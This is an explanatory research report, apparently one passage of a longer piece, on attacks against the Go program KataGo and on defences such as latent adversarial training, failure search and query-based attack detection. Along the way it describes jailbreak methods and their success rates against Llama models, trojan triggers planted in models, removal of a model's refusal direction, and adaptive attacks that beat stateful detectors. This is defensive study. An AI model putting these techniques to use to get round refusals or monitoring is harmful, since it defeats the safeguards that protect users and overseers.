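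The most useful idea for Go may be to train the victim in small steps. In the nine rounds of retraining, the adversaries already received most of the computing. But in each round the victim trained until it reliably beat the latest adversary, which may have encouraged it to memorise that adversary's ring. Under the two-speed method, the victim would change only slightly before the adversary trained again. If each step used as much computing as one of those rounds, hundreds of steps would use more than KataGo's entire training. An adversary should recover faster from a small change than from a full round of defence, but how much faster is unknown.

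## Latent training and attack detection: evidence from outside games

Training a Go program against attackers also takes computing power to train the attackers. In the nine rounds of retraining, Tseng and colleagues used 5,114 GPU-days for attacks and 282 for defences, a ratio of about 18 to 1. Two of the alternatives they suggest, relaxed and latent adversarial training, would find failures faster. A third, stateful detection, would aim to detect attackers while they are still learning. Researchers have studied these ideas mainly in image classifiers and language models.

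### Why attacks cost more than defences

The ratio of 18 to 1 includes the ninth adversary, which took 1,005 GPU-days and was never used to train a victim. It also includes the first victim's training, which used the existing cyclic adversary. Without those two, eight adversaries took 4,110 GPU-days, and the victims that learned to beat them took 221. The gap was largest for the fourth adversary, which took 1,195 GPU-days to train, while the next victim learned to beat it in 12 GPU-days.

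A victim learns from games in which the trap has already worked, while an adversary has to discover the trap by trial and error and finds out whether a plan succeeded only at the end of a long game. Each adversary move takes a search of 600 visits, and about 300 of those run the victim's much larger network. The victim then runs its own search before replying.

An adversary with gray-box access also cannot calculate which changes would do the most damage. A developer looking for weaknesses in their own program can use its weights to calculate this.

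The average defence took 31 GPU-days. If each attack had also taken 31, the compute used for nine rounds would have been enough for about 86 rounds. All nine adversaries used rings, so more rounds would help only if they produced different kinds of attack.

### Training on descriptions of failures

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training for failures that an adversary cannot produce. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) gives the example of a program that behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has factored. An adversary can't trigger the failure during training without factoring the number, but somebody may publish the factors later.

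The adversary can still describe the situation as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano calls such a description a pseudo-input. Training then works as follows:

1. The adversary proposes a description.
2. An overseer estimates how likely the program is to behave unacceptably in a situation that fits it.
3. Training penalises the program according to that estimate.

Christiano requires that a program be able to behave acceptably under every description the adversary may use, and that the adversary be able to find a bad description easily if there is one. The first condition excludes descriptions that assume the failure, such as "a position in which the program blunders" in Go, because no program could pass the test.

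Hubinger would also weight each description by how likely it is to come up. For a description $\alpha$, the penalty is based on

$$P(\alpha)\times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour}\mid\alpha)$$

This lets training ignore far-fetched situations, but the weights are harder to choose when there is an opponent. Large rings almost never appear in ordinary Go, so their $P(\alpha)$ would be tiny, yet they appear in nearly every game against a cyclic adversary. The probabilities would have to account for opponents who deliberately create rare situations.

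A useful description in Go might be "the ring has four liberties and the group inside it has three". Such a position is easy to construct once somebody has thought of it, unlike the factors of RSA-2048. KataGo's hand-made training positions already use a mild form of relaxation, because its developer can set up a new kind of ring without finding the hundred moves that lead to it. Full relaxation would let an overseer judge a whole class of positions without setting up any of them.

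The overseer is the main difficulty because it has to predict how a network would behave in situations it cannot run. This requires reliable tools for inspecting the network's internal workings. Hubinger's post is a research proposal and leaves open how good those tools could become.

### Disturbing a network's activations

Latent adversarial training is easier to put into practice. It treats a network as two parts in sequence. The first part, $f$, turns an input $x$ into activations, and the second part, $g$, turns the activations into an output. During training, an attacker adds a disturbance $\delta$ to the activations between the two parts. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the aim as

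$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\;L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y_i$ is the correct output for example $x_i$, and $L$ measures how wrong the network's output is. The attacker chooses the disturbance that makes the output most wrong, within a size limit $\epsilon$. Training then adjusts the weights to make the network give the correct output despite the disturbance.

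The attacker starts with a small disturbance and calculates which direction would increase the error fastest. It takes a step that way, shrinks the disturbance if it exceeds the limit, and repeats. This takes a handful of passes through the network, whereas an adversary in Go needs about a million games.

A simple case shows why the direction of a disturbance matters. Suppose the network gives the right answer whenever $w\cdot\ell$ is positive, where $\ell$ is the list of $n$ activations and $w$ is a list of weights. The worst disturbance of size $\epsilon$ lowers this score by $\epsilon\|w\|$, while a random one of the same size typically changes it by only $\epsilon\|w\|/\sqrt n$. In KataGo's December 2023 network, a layer holds 384 numbers for each of the 361 points on the board, or 138,624 in total, so the worst disturbance would change the score about 370 times as much as a typical random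 one. Real networks are not this simple, but training with random noise is still a much weaker preparation than training against the worst disturbance.

Ordinary adversarial training makes small changes to the input, which works for images because a pixel can become slightly darker. Small changes aren't possible in Go, where a stone is either on a point or not, or in text, where there is nothing halfway between two words. Latent training changes the network's activations instead. These can change by any amount, so the method could apply to a Go network without much alteration.

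### Results in image and text models

Casper and colleagues tested whether latent training protects a model against failures its developers have not thought of. They planted some of these failures as trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model give a particular wrong response. For example, a patch in an image might always produce the same false label. They then trained each model further on clean data without the triggers, comparing latent training, random disturbances to the activations, and adversarial training that changes the input. For text, the last method changed the numbers that represent each word.

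The image test used a standard classifier with eight trojans, and 18 kinds of attack not used in training. The researchers measured the best available trade-offs between accuracy on ordinary images and robustness. Latent training improved these trade-offs by 68% more than input-based training did, both for the new attacks and for trojans triggered by a patch. For trojans triggered by a natural feature of the image, the advantage was only 1.5%. Input-based training left most versions of the model more vulnerable to the new attacks than before.

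The advantage was much smaller in text. For a model that detects descriptions of injuries, latent training was about 1% better, both on trojans and on misleading passages that people had written for an earlier study. In a third test, the team tried to make the language model Llama 2 forget both harmful text and trojans that had been planted in it. Latent training removed the same trojans better than input-based training with one dataset but worse with another. With some settings, all three methods strengthened the trojans.

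A trojan is a reasonable stand-in for Go programs' weakness with rings, since both cause failures in situations that normal training rarely includes. But somebody planted the trojans by teaching the model a specific wrong response, while Go programs seem to misjudge rings because they never learned the right response. Disrupting a planted response may be easier than supplying missing knowledge.

Casper and colleagues also found latent training less predictable than the alternative. Results depended heavily on which layer they disturbed, and they had no principled way to choose $\epsilon$.

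### Training against a chosen failure

The attacker in those experiments could aim for any error. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) gave it a specific target. For each harmful request, the attacker searched for a disturbance that would make a language model comply, and the model was trained to refuse despite it. The attacker applied the disturbance at four layers spread through the network, and only while the model was processing the request.

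The team tested the models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The table gives the jailbreaks' success rates against Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The last column shows results for refusal training combined with disturbances to both the activations and the numbers that represent the words.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with disturbances |
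|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Another language model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| The attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Automated search for a trigger text (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Automated search for a trigger text (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

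PAIR, AutoPrompt and GCG search for prompts that work on the model under test, so these figures are better evidence than success against a fixed list of prompts would be. But all three methods are older than the defence, and nobody had redesigned them to beat it. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from disturbing the activations, because the last column adds two kinds of disturbance at once.

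The defence lowered the model's score on a broad test of knowledge from 63.8% to 61.3%, and training took nine times as many passes through the network as refusal training alone. Both the drop in score and the added computation are small by the standards of adversarial training.

A comparison on Llama 2 is closer to the problem in Go, because an existing defence, R2D2, searches for real attack texts during training, much as the nine rounds of retraining searched for real Go attacks. Latent training matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, using over 700 times fewer passes through the model and about 36 times less GPU time. Disturbing activations can therefore replace a slow search for real attacks in at least one setting where both are possible.

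Sheshadri and colleagues still found prompts by hand that worked on the defended Llama 3, although they describe the search as relatively difficult. They also report that training with attacks that had no specific target gave much worse protection against some jailbreaks. Developers can only target a failure they know about, so training a Go program to resist disturbances that make a doomed ring look safe might not have prepared it for the gift attack.

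### Attacks made for the defended model

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examines an attack that uses the defended model's own activations. In many language models, one direction in activation space largely controls whether the model refuses. An attacker with the weights can estimate that direction and remove it, which tends to make the model comply.

The study compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: one with ordinary safety training, one trained with disturbances to its word representations, and one trained with disturbances to its fourth layer (latent training). The latent-trained model resisted attack better than the others when the refusal direction being removed came from a different model, but it was the most vulnerable of the three when the direction came from the model itself. Latent training had concentrated the information about refusal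 in fewer directions, which made it easier to remove.

This resembles the results in Go, where retrained networks beat existing adversaries but lost to new ones. Casper and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who can edit activations, so the study doesn't test what they set out to achieve. A Go opponent can't edit activations either and can only affect the network by placing stones on the board. But the study shows that a defence can look effective against an attack built for another model while making an attack built for the defended model easier.

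*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), which proposes a rival method, says latent training requires more than 150,000 training examples and cites evidence that it can severely reduce a model's usefulness. This assessment is harsher than the small losses in Llama 3 suggest. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) keeps the basic approach but tries to make it more efficient, partly by updating only some of the model's weights.

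### What latent training would do to a Go network

In Go, $x$ would be a board position, and the correct output $y$ would be the moves the search preferred and the result of the game. The correct output stays the same however much the attacker disturbs the activations. If a disturbance makes the activations for an ordinary position resemble those for a closed ring, training still teaches the network to give the correct output for the ordinary position.

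That could help in positions like the one on the 11-by-11 test board, where closing the ring made the transformer wrongly favour White. But closing a ring can change which side is winning. A network that learned to disregard rings would misjudge the two-headed dragon, which lives only because of its ring.

Another problem is that self-play games rarely correct the network's misjudgement of rings, so latent training on these games would reinforce the error. Positions with rings would need corrected results, for example from games in which an adversary captures the ring.

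The disturbed activations may also correspond to no possible board, since, as Casper and colleagues point out, real inputs cannot produce every set of activations. They see some advantage in this, because the attacker can reach failures for which nobody has found an input. To keep disturbances realistic, they limit activations to the range seen in the current batch of examples. This rules out extreme values but still allows combinations that no arrangement of stones would produce.

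If a network resisted every disturbance up to size $\epsilon$, it would also handle any real position whose activations lay within $\epsilon$ of a training example with the same correct output. This helps only if $\epsilon$ is large enough to include the positions an attacker would use. If $\epsilon$ is too large, the network uses capacity on situations that never occur and may play worse in ordinary games. Wang and colleagues' pairs of closed and broken rings could help in choosing $\epsilon$, since the distance between the activations for the two positions in a pair shows how much a real ring changes them.

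Other disturbances would match real positions that no opponent could reach against a strong program. Training on those is wasteful but not necessarily harmful.

The compute required would probably be manageable. Nine times the 282 GPU-days spent on defence would be 2,538 GPU-days, about half of what the attacks used. The real figure should be lower, because much of the compute for training a Go program goes to playing games, which latent training would not slow down. A fair test would train a new cyclic adversary against the resulting program and let that program search, since the most important attacks still work when it searches for thousands of visits.

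### Searching for varied failures

Another way to reduce the work of attacking a program is to search directly for positions it plays badly, without training an opponent. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this, MADRID, and its use on the football program TiZero. TiZero had trained for 45 days and had beaten earlier programs by a wide margin.

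Each test situation, which they call a level, specifies where the ball and 20 of the players start. The goalkeepers stay near their goals. MADRID sorts levels into 160 cells according to the position of the ball, and keeps a separate set of cells for each of 51 reference players. These are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots that come with the game. The search then repeats four steps:

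1. Pick a stored level and its reference player.
2. Move the players and the ball slightly at random.
3. Estimate how much better the reference player does than TiZero from the new starting point.
4. Store the new level if its cell is empty or if it exposes a larger gap than the level already there.

The gap is an estimate of regret, the difference between the best possible result and the result a player actually gets. For a level $\theta$, it is

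$$\tilde R(\theta)=V_\theta(\text{reference},\text{TiZero})-V_\theta(\text{TiZero},\text{TiZero})$$

where $V$ is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if the second does and 0 if neither does within 128 steps. A full game lasts 3,000. If the reference player scores against TiZero, and TiZero fails to score against itself from the same position, the regret is 1. The reference player doesn't have to be good overall, since it only needs to do better in that situation. Nor does the search need access to TiZero's weights.

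In about 90% of the stored levels, a weaker reference player did better than TiZero. The reference player scored in about 70%. The failures included:

- passing to players who were clearly offside
- shooting into TiZero's own goal
- failing to tackle an opponent who ran slowly with the ball
- shooting from a narrow angle when a better position was available
- keeping the ball when a teammate had a better chance to score

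Choosing starting positions completely at random found almost no failures, because TiZero was stronger than the reference players in typical situations. A version that kept the best starting position in each cell but always tried entirely new ones did well at first, then fell behind. Making small changes to known failures was a more effective way to find worse ones.

Luck probably inflates some of the scores, because Samvelyan and colleagues averaged four runs per level and the same position can lead to different results. Suppose TiZero and a reference player each score in a quarter of runs and never concede. The reference player would score in all four runs, and TiZero in none, about once in 800 tries. The search keeps the highest estimate it finds for each of the archive's 8,160 cells, which favours lucky results. Luck is unlikely to explain consistent patterns such as the offside passes,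 but replaying the stored levels many more times would give more accurate figures.

The team left retraining TiZero on these failures to future work, so MADRID shows that weaknesses can be found but doesn't yet show that they can be removed. Samvelyan took that step in language models with a related method called Rainbow Teaming, which evolves a varied set of prompts that make a model misbehave. Meta used it both to test and to improve the safety of its Llama 3 models.

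A version for Go could sort positions into cells by the size of the ring, its liberties and the shape of the stones inside. It would add or remove a few stones at a time and play out each new position, which takes far fewer moves than a whole game. Keeping the worst position in each cell would address the trained adversaries' tendency to settle on one shape and repeat it.

The reference players would need to be chosen carefully, because older versions of KataGo also misjudge rings and would rarely defend one better than the current version. The cyclic adversary would be useful for attacking, since it captures rings that KataGo leaves alone. Networks from different stages of retraining might also handle different shapes correctly.

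The categories limit what this search can find. A grid that describes rings would never have found the gift attack. More general categories, such as the stage of the game and the number of groups with few liberties, would cover more kinds of mistake but might take much longer to find any particular one.

### Recognising an attacker from its queries

The stateful defence that Tseng and colleagues cite, which Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2020, detects attacks on image classifiers. An attacker without access to a classifier's weights usually changes one image slightly, checks the answer and repeats this many times. Each query looks harmless, but together they form a cluster of near-copies that ordinary users would hardly ever send.

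The detector stores each user's past queries in a compressed form, $e(q)$, that places similar images close together. For a new query $q$, it finds the $k$ most similar old ones and calculates their average distance:

$$d(q)=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big\|e(q)-e(q_j)\big\|$$

If the average falls below a threshold, the system flags the account. The defence is called stateful because its decision depends on past queries as well as the current one.

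Detectors of this kind initially did very well against standard attacks. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), Feng and colleagues tested recent ones against attackers who adapted to the detector. In several tests, attacks that had almost always failed now succeeded almost every time. The original results therefore showed only that the detectors could recognise existing attacks.

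A detector for Go would need a different measure of similarity. Successive positions in a game differ by only a stone or two, so one that compared single positions would flag every player. People also repeat popular openings and study the same position many times. A better detector would compare whole games and look for accounts that keep steering the program into the same unusual shapes.

An attacker who trains against a private copy of KataGo sends no queries to anyone else's computer, so a detector has no history to examine. A program that runs only on its owner's server is easier to defend. An adversary that makes 150 moves in a training game, each with a full search, queries the victim's network about 45,000 times, or around 45 billion times over a million games. A normal game server doesn't answer such queries, because it shows players only the chosen move. An attacker who learned from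 the games alone would still need a great many of them, and a million would take 27 years at 100 games a day. Simple limits on each account could therefore provide much of the protection of a detector, provided that the attacker couldn't open thousands of accounts.

Neither limits nor detection would stop an attack developed elsewhere. A player who has learned at home to use the cyclic attack against KataGo can use it by hand in a single game against a different program on a server.

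## KataGo's public training run as evidence

A developer can keep changing the program under attack instead of trying to detect attackers. Nobody seems to have tested this kind of online defence in Go at full speed, but KataGo's public training run resembles a slow version of it. According to KataGo's website, volunteers have been generating self-play games for the run since November 2020. By mid-November 2026 they had contributed more than 106 million games, and the run had published 958 networks. Since December 2022, David Wu has been adding positions from known attacks, while researchers have trained new attackers against the repaired networks.

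### How an online defence would work

Most attacks on Go programs have trained against a victim that stays fixed. This helps the attacker a great deal, because an adversary needs about a million games to learn, and its early games are only useful if the victim still makes the same mistakes later. An online defence would remove that advantage by repeating four steps:

1. The program records the games it plays.
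2. The developer, or an automatic filter, picks out suspicious losses, such as games in which the program lost a huge group while it put its chance of winning above 99%.
3. The program trains on positions from those games, mixed with ordinary self-play so that it doesn't get worse at normal Go.
4. The new network replaces the old one, and the attacker has to adapt.

The result depends on which side is faster. Suppose the attacker takes time $a$ to find an attack that works, and the defender takes time $r$ to repair the program after the attack is first used. If the attacker starts searching again only after each repair, the program is vulnerable for a share

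$$\frac{r}{a+r}$$

of the time. To bring this down to 10%, attacks would have to take nine times as long to find as to repair. An attacker that keeps a second attack in reserve does better than the formula suggests. Tseng's team had two against the December 2023 network, one with rings and one with gifts.

An online defence also works best when attackers can't keep an old copy of the program, but anyone can keep one of KataGo. An attacker with a copy can prepare in private and only has to use the attack before the next repair. Even a fast repair comes after at least one loss, which matters little in a casual game but could be serious in other settings.

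### An attacker that followed the run

Tseng and colleagues trained one of the attackers, a cyclic adversary, against a changing victim, moving it to newer KataGo networks as they came out. They used 17 networks, released between 17 August and 11 December 2023. KataGo trained for about 1.2 billion steps in that time, but the adversary kept up and later won 65% of games against the December 2023 network.

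The attack kept beating newer KataGo networks without any further training. Its win rate fell substantially only after Wu added positions from its games to KataGo's training data in February 2024, by which time KataGo had trained for almost another billion steps. Ordinary updates therefore gave little protection against this attack. However, those updates were not a response to it, since the ring positions in the training data before then came from other attacks. The experiment shows what happens when a victim changes, but it is weaker evidence about a victim that changes in response to its attacker.

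The gift adversary was much more sensitive to changes in the victim. It did not carry over to older KataGo networks, and against the June 2022 network it won no games even when KataGo used only four visits. Wu examined some older networks and found that they also misjudged the positions the adversary creates, so they had the same weakness, but the adversary probably couldn't steer them into those positions.

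An attacker may not need to train against a recent version of its target. The ninth adversary from the retraining rounds had trained only against the June 2022 network and networks the team had privately trained from it. It still won 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096 against KataGo's December 2023 network, which had a different design and a year of training on ring positions.

### The repair of February 2024

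By May 2024, KataGo rarely lost to either of the two adversaries whose positions Wu had added in February. The cyclic adversary's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary's from 91% to 0%.

The timing is good evidence that the new positions caused the first of these falls, since the cyclic adversary had been beating one network after another until those positions were added. Its win rate also fell faster than the original adversary's had after the first repair, which took several hundred million training steps to have a large effect. Perhaps a network that has already learned about some rings learns new ones faster. The gift result is harder to interpret, because the gift adversary had failed against other networks that nobody had repaired.

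The repair did no visible harm to KataGo's ordinary play. Its estimated rating at 64 visits rose slightly, from 3,951 to 3,967. However, the network had also trained for five more months, which could hide a small loss of strength from the repair, and there is no unrepaired copy with the same amount of training for comparison. This problem applies to the run's evidence in general, because KataGo's developers also change the data, the search and the size of the network, so it is rarely possible to isolate the effect of one change.

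In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he also calls the underlying problem unsolved. These claims can both be true because an attacker will look for the few positions KataGo still gets wrong, rather than sampling at random.

The next attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained found such positions and won most of its games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits. Its training started from the cyclic adversary of May 2023, which predates both attacks Wu had just added. The ring in its attack is longer and larger than the original one. The team stopped training because games against a victim with so much search had come to require a lot of compute. The attacker's win rate was still rising at that point, so more training might have produced a stronger attack.

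### Time and cost on each side

Researchers have trained cyclic attackers against three stages of the repaired program. All three started from an existing cyclic adversary, and the training figures below don't include that adversary's original training.

| KataGo network | Further attack training, in GPU-days | As a share of the network's training | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
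| May 2023 | 1,155 | 4.5% | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 3.3% | 65% |
| May 2024 | 293 | 0.7% | 75% |

If each repair left fewer attacks to find, new attackers should have needed more compute to train and won less often, but the opposite happened. Three attackers are too few to establish a trend, and the team also had better training settings by the end and some bad luck with the second attacker. Still, nothing in these results suggests that KataGo was getting close to robust.

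The compute used for the defence is harder to separate out. KataGo's training used about 8,000 GPU-days between the December and May networks, nearly all of it for ordinary self-play. In 2023, a few tenths of a percent of games started from prepared positions. If the share was still about 0.3%, and those games took as much compute as any others, they used around 24 GPU-days, about a twelfth of what the next attack used. Wu also had to spend time choosing the positions.

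Repairs therefore take little compute, as they did in the nine rounds of retraining, but they are slow. The attacker's 293 GPU-days would take about ten days on 30 V100 GPUs. If KataGo needed a month to learn each repair, it would be vulnerable 75% of the time by the formula above.

Even this assumes that the developer hears about each attack immediately. Tseng's team reported theirs to Wu, who could add the right positions to the training run straight away. An attacker who wanted to keep winning would say nothing, and might lose some games on purpose to avoid attention.

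### Attacks that a person can copy

The Go expert on Tseng's team studied the trained adversaries' games, then tried to reproduce their attacks without computer help. *Positional adversarial training* includes the games he won, all against the December 2023 network.

| Attack | Date of the win | KataGo's visits | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | 10 March 2024 | 1 | Several at 256 and 512 visits failed |
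| Cyclic, from the attacker that followed the run | 19 May 2024 | 512 | More than 20 |
| Cyclic, with the larger ring | 4 July 2024 | 4,096 | 3 |

At one visit per move, KataGo was easy to trick into giving away stones. It was harder to keep its lead small enough for those stones to matter, and in some earlier attempts the expert gained stones this way but still lost on points. In the game he won, he set up three places where KataGo might make the mistake. It made the mistake in two of them, which brought two of his dead groups back to life.

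The second attack was the hardest to copy. In many attempts, the expert surrounded the completed ring, but KataGo saved it in time. He eventually won with move 277, which both threatened to cut off a tail of KataGo's stones and filled one of the ring's liberties. Connecting the tail would have lost the ring at once, so KataGo played elsewhere and he captured the tail. KataGo could still have saved the ring, and kept a considerable lead, by capturing part of the group inside it. It played elsewhere again and lost the ring. Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo also misplays the critical move with 4,096 visits.

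The trained adversary doesn't seem to use this trick. The expert understood the weakness well enough to find his own way of hiding the danger, and an online defence trained only on the adversary's games would not have encountered that method.

The attack with the larger ring was much easier. The expert gave the groups around the ring many liberties, so that KataGo would have to look further ahead to see that it couldn't capture any of them in time. He won on his third attempt, with KataGo using eight times as many visits as in the previous attack. An online defence would have had two failed attacks to learn from before that loss, and with only three attempts, a detector looking for an unusual number of queries would have had almost nothing to detect.

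None of these games tests the February 2024 repair. The expert chose the December network even for the larger ring so he could compare how difficult the attacks were. He has not published a win by hand against the May 2024 network, although the trained attacker's results make one seem likely.

### From convolutional networks to transformers

Larger convolutional networks were about to supersede the May 2024 network when Tseng's team attacked it. KataGo had uploaded the first of them on 2 May 2024, and they soon became its strongest. The team did not attack them because running them would have meant merging a new version of KataGo into the team's modified copy.

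KataGo's later releases have focused on strength, new features and reliability. Version 1.16.0, released in April 2025, began recording data for networks that estimate the value of each possible move, and added support for boards of up to 50 by 50. The October 2025 release fixed bugs and added an experimental cache for evaluations. In March 2026, an outside researcher contributed a strong network trained mostly on the run's public data, using a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights). An even larger network followed in April, and the run began using it for self-play.

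The biggest change came that summer, when KataGo began moving to transformers. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official version to support them. According to KataGo's update log, the new networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. On 25 August, KataGo announced that the first transformers had been uploaded and that self-play would soon switch to them. By mid-November, the strongest reliably rated network in the run was a transformer. It may be possible to improve these networks further, since training problems have probably kept them weaker than they should be, according to an update on 15 September.

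This removes one objection to transformers as a defence, that the 2024 design reduced playing strength. KataGo's developers now have a reason to use transformers whether or not transformers are more robust.

Users adopted the transformers quickly too. AI Sensei, a website that analyses people's Go games, switched its servers to KataGo's strongest transformer within about a week. Its announcement, *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights at about the same speed. KataGo was already extremely good at ordinary fights when it lost to the cyclic adversary, so making fewer mistakes in them may not make it more robust to such attacks.

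The run's own ratings can't show whether the new networks are robust either, because the more than two million games behind them were all between KataGo networks. According to the website, the games use a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. This helps if one network happens to do well against another, but none of the networks has trained to exploit a particular opponent.

### A win by ordinary means

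People can also beat KataGo without exploiting a blind spot if they have a large enough head start. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1, according to the Hong Kong news report *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報財經新聞, 2026). Shin received a two-stone handicap and had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds.

羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, values Shin's handicap at about 17 points. He protected that lead by opening with the flying dagger, a long corner sequence that fills much of the board early and leaves less room for a comeback, then defending well and playing an accurate endgame. This took exceptional skill at ordinary Go. By contrast, the expert who used the cyclic attack on an earlier KataGo bot gave the bot a nine-stone handicap and still won. If the transformers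 make KataGo strong enough to beat Shin at the same handicap, that win will not show that they can handle the cyclic attack.

### What nobody has tested

No published study seems to have tested KataGo's 2026 transformers on ring positions or trained a new attacker against them, so their robustness is unknown. The same appears to be true of the larger convolutional networks that KataGo introduced in May 2024, so the published record of new attacks on the run ends more than two years ago. The lack of newer attacks is not evidence that these networks are safe, because there is no sign that anyone has tried to attack them and failed.

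The vision transformer lost to a cyclic attacker, but it was small, had trained only briefly and had never seen prepared ring positions. KataGo's transformers belong to a run with far more data, and they may have learned from the ring positions in it. If they generalise better from those examples than the convolutional networks did, they could be much harder to attack. But they may have memorised the known shapes, as those networks seem to have done.

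Playing the existing adversaries against a transformer, or training new ones, will probably require adapting the adversary's search to a version of KataGo that can run the new networks.
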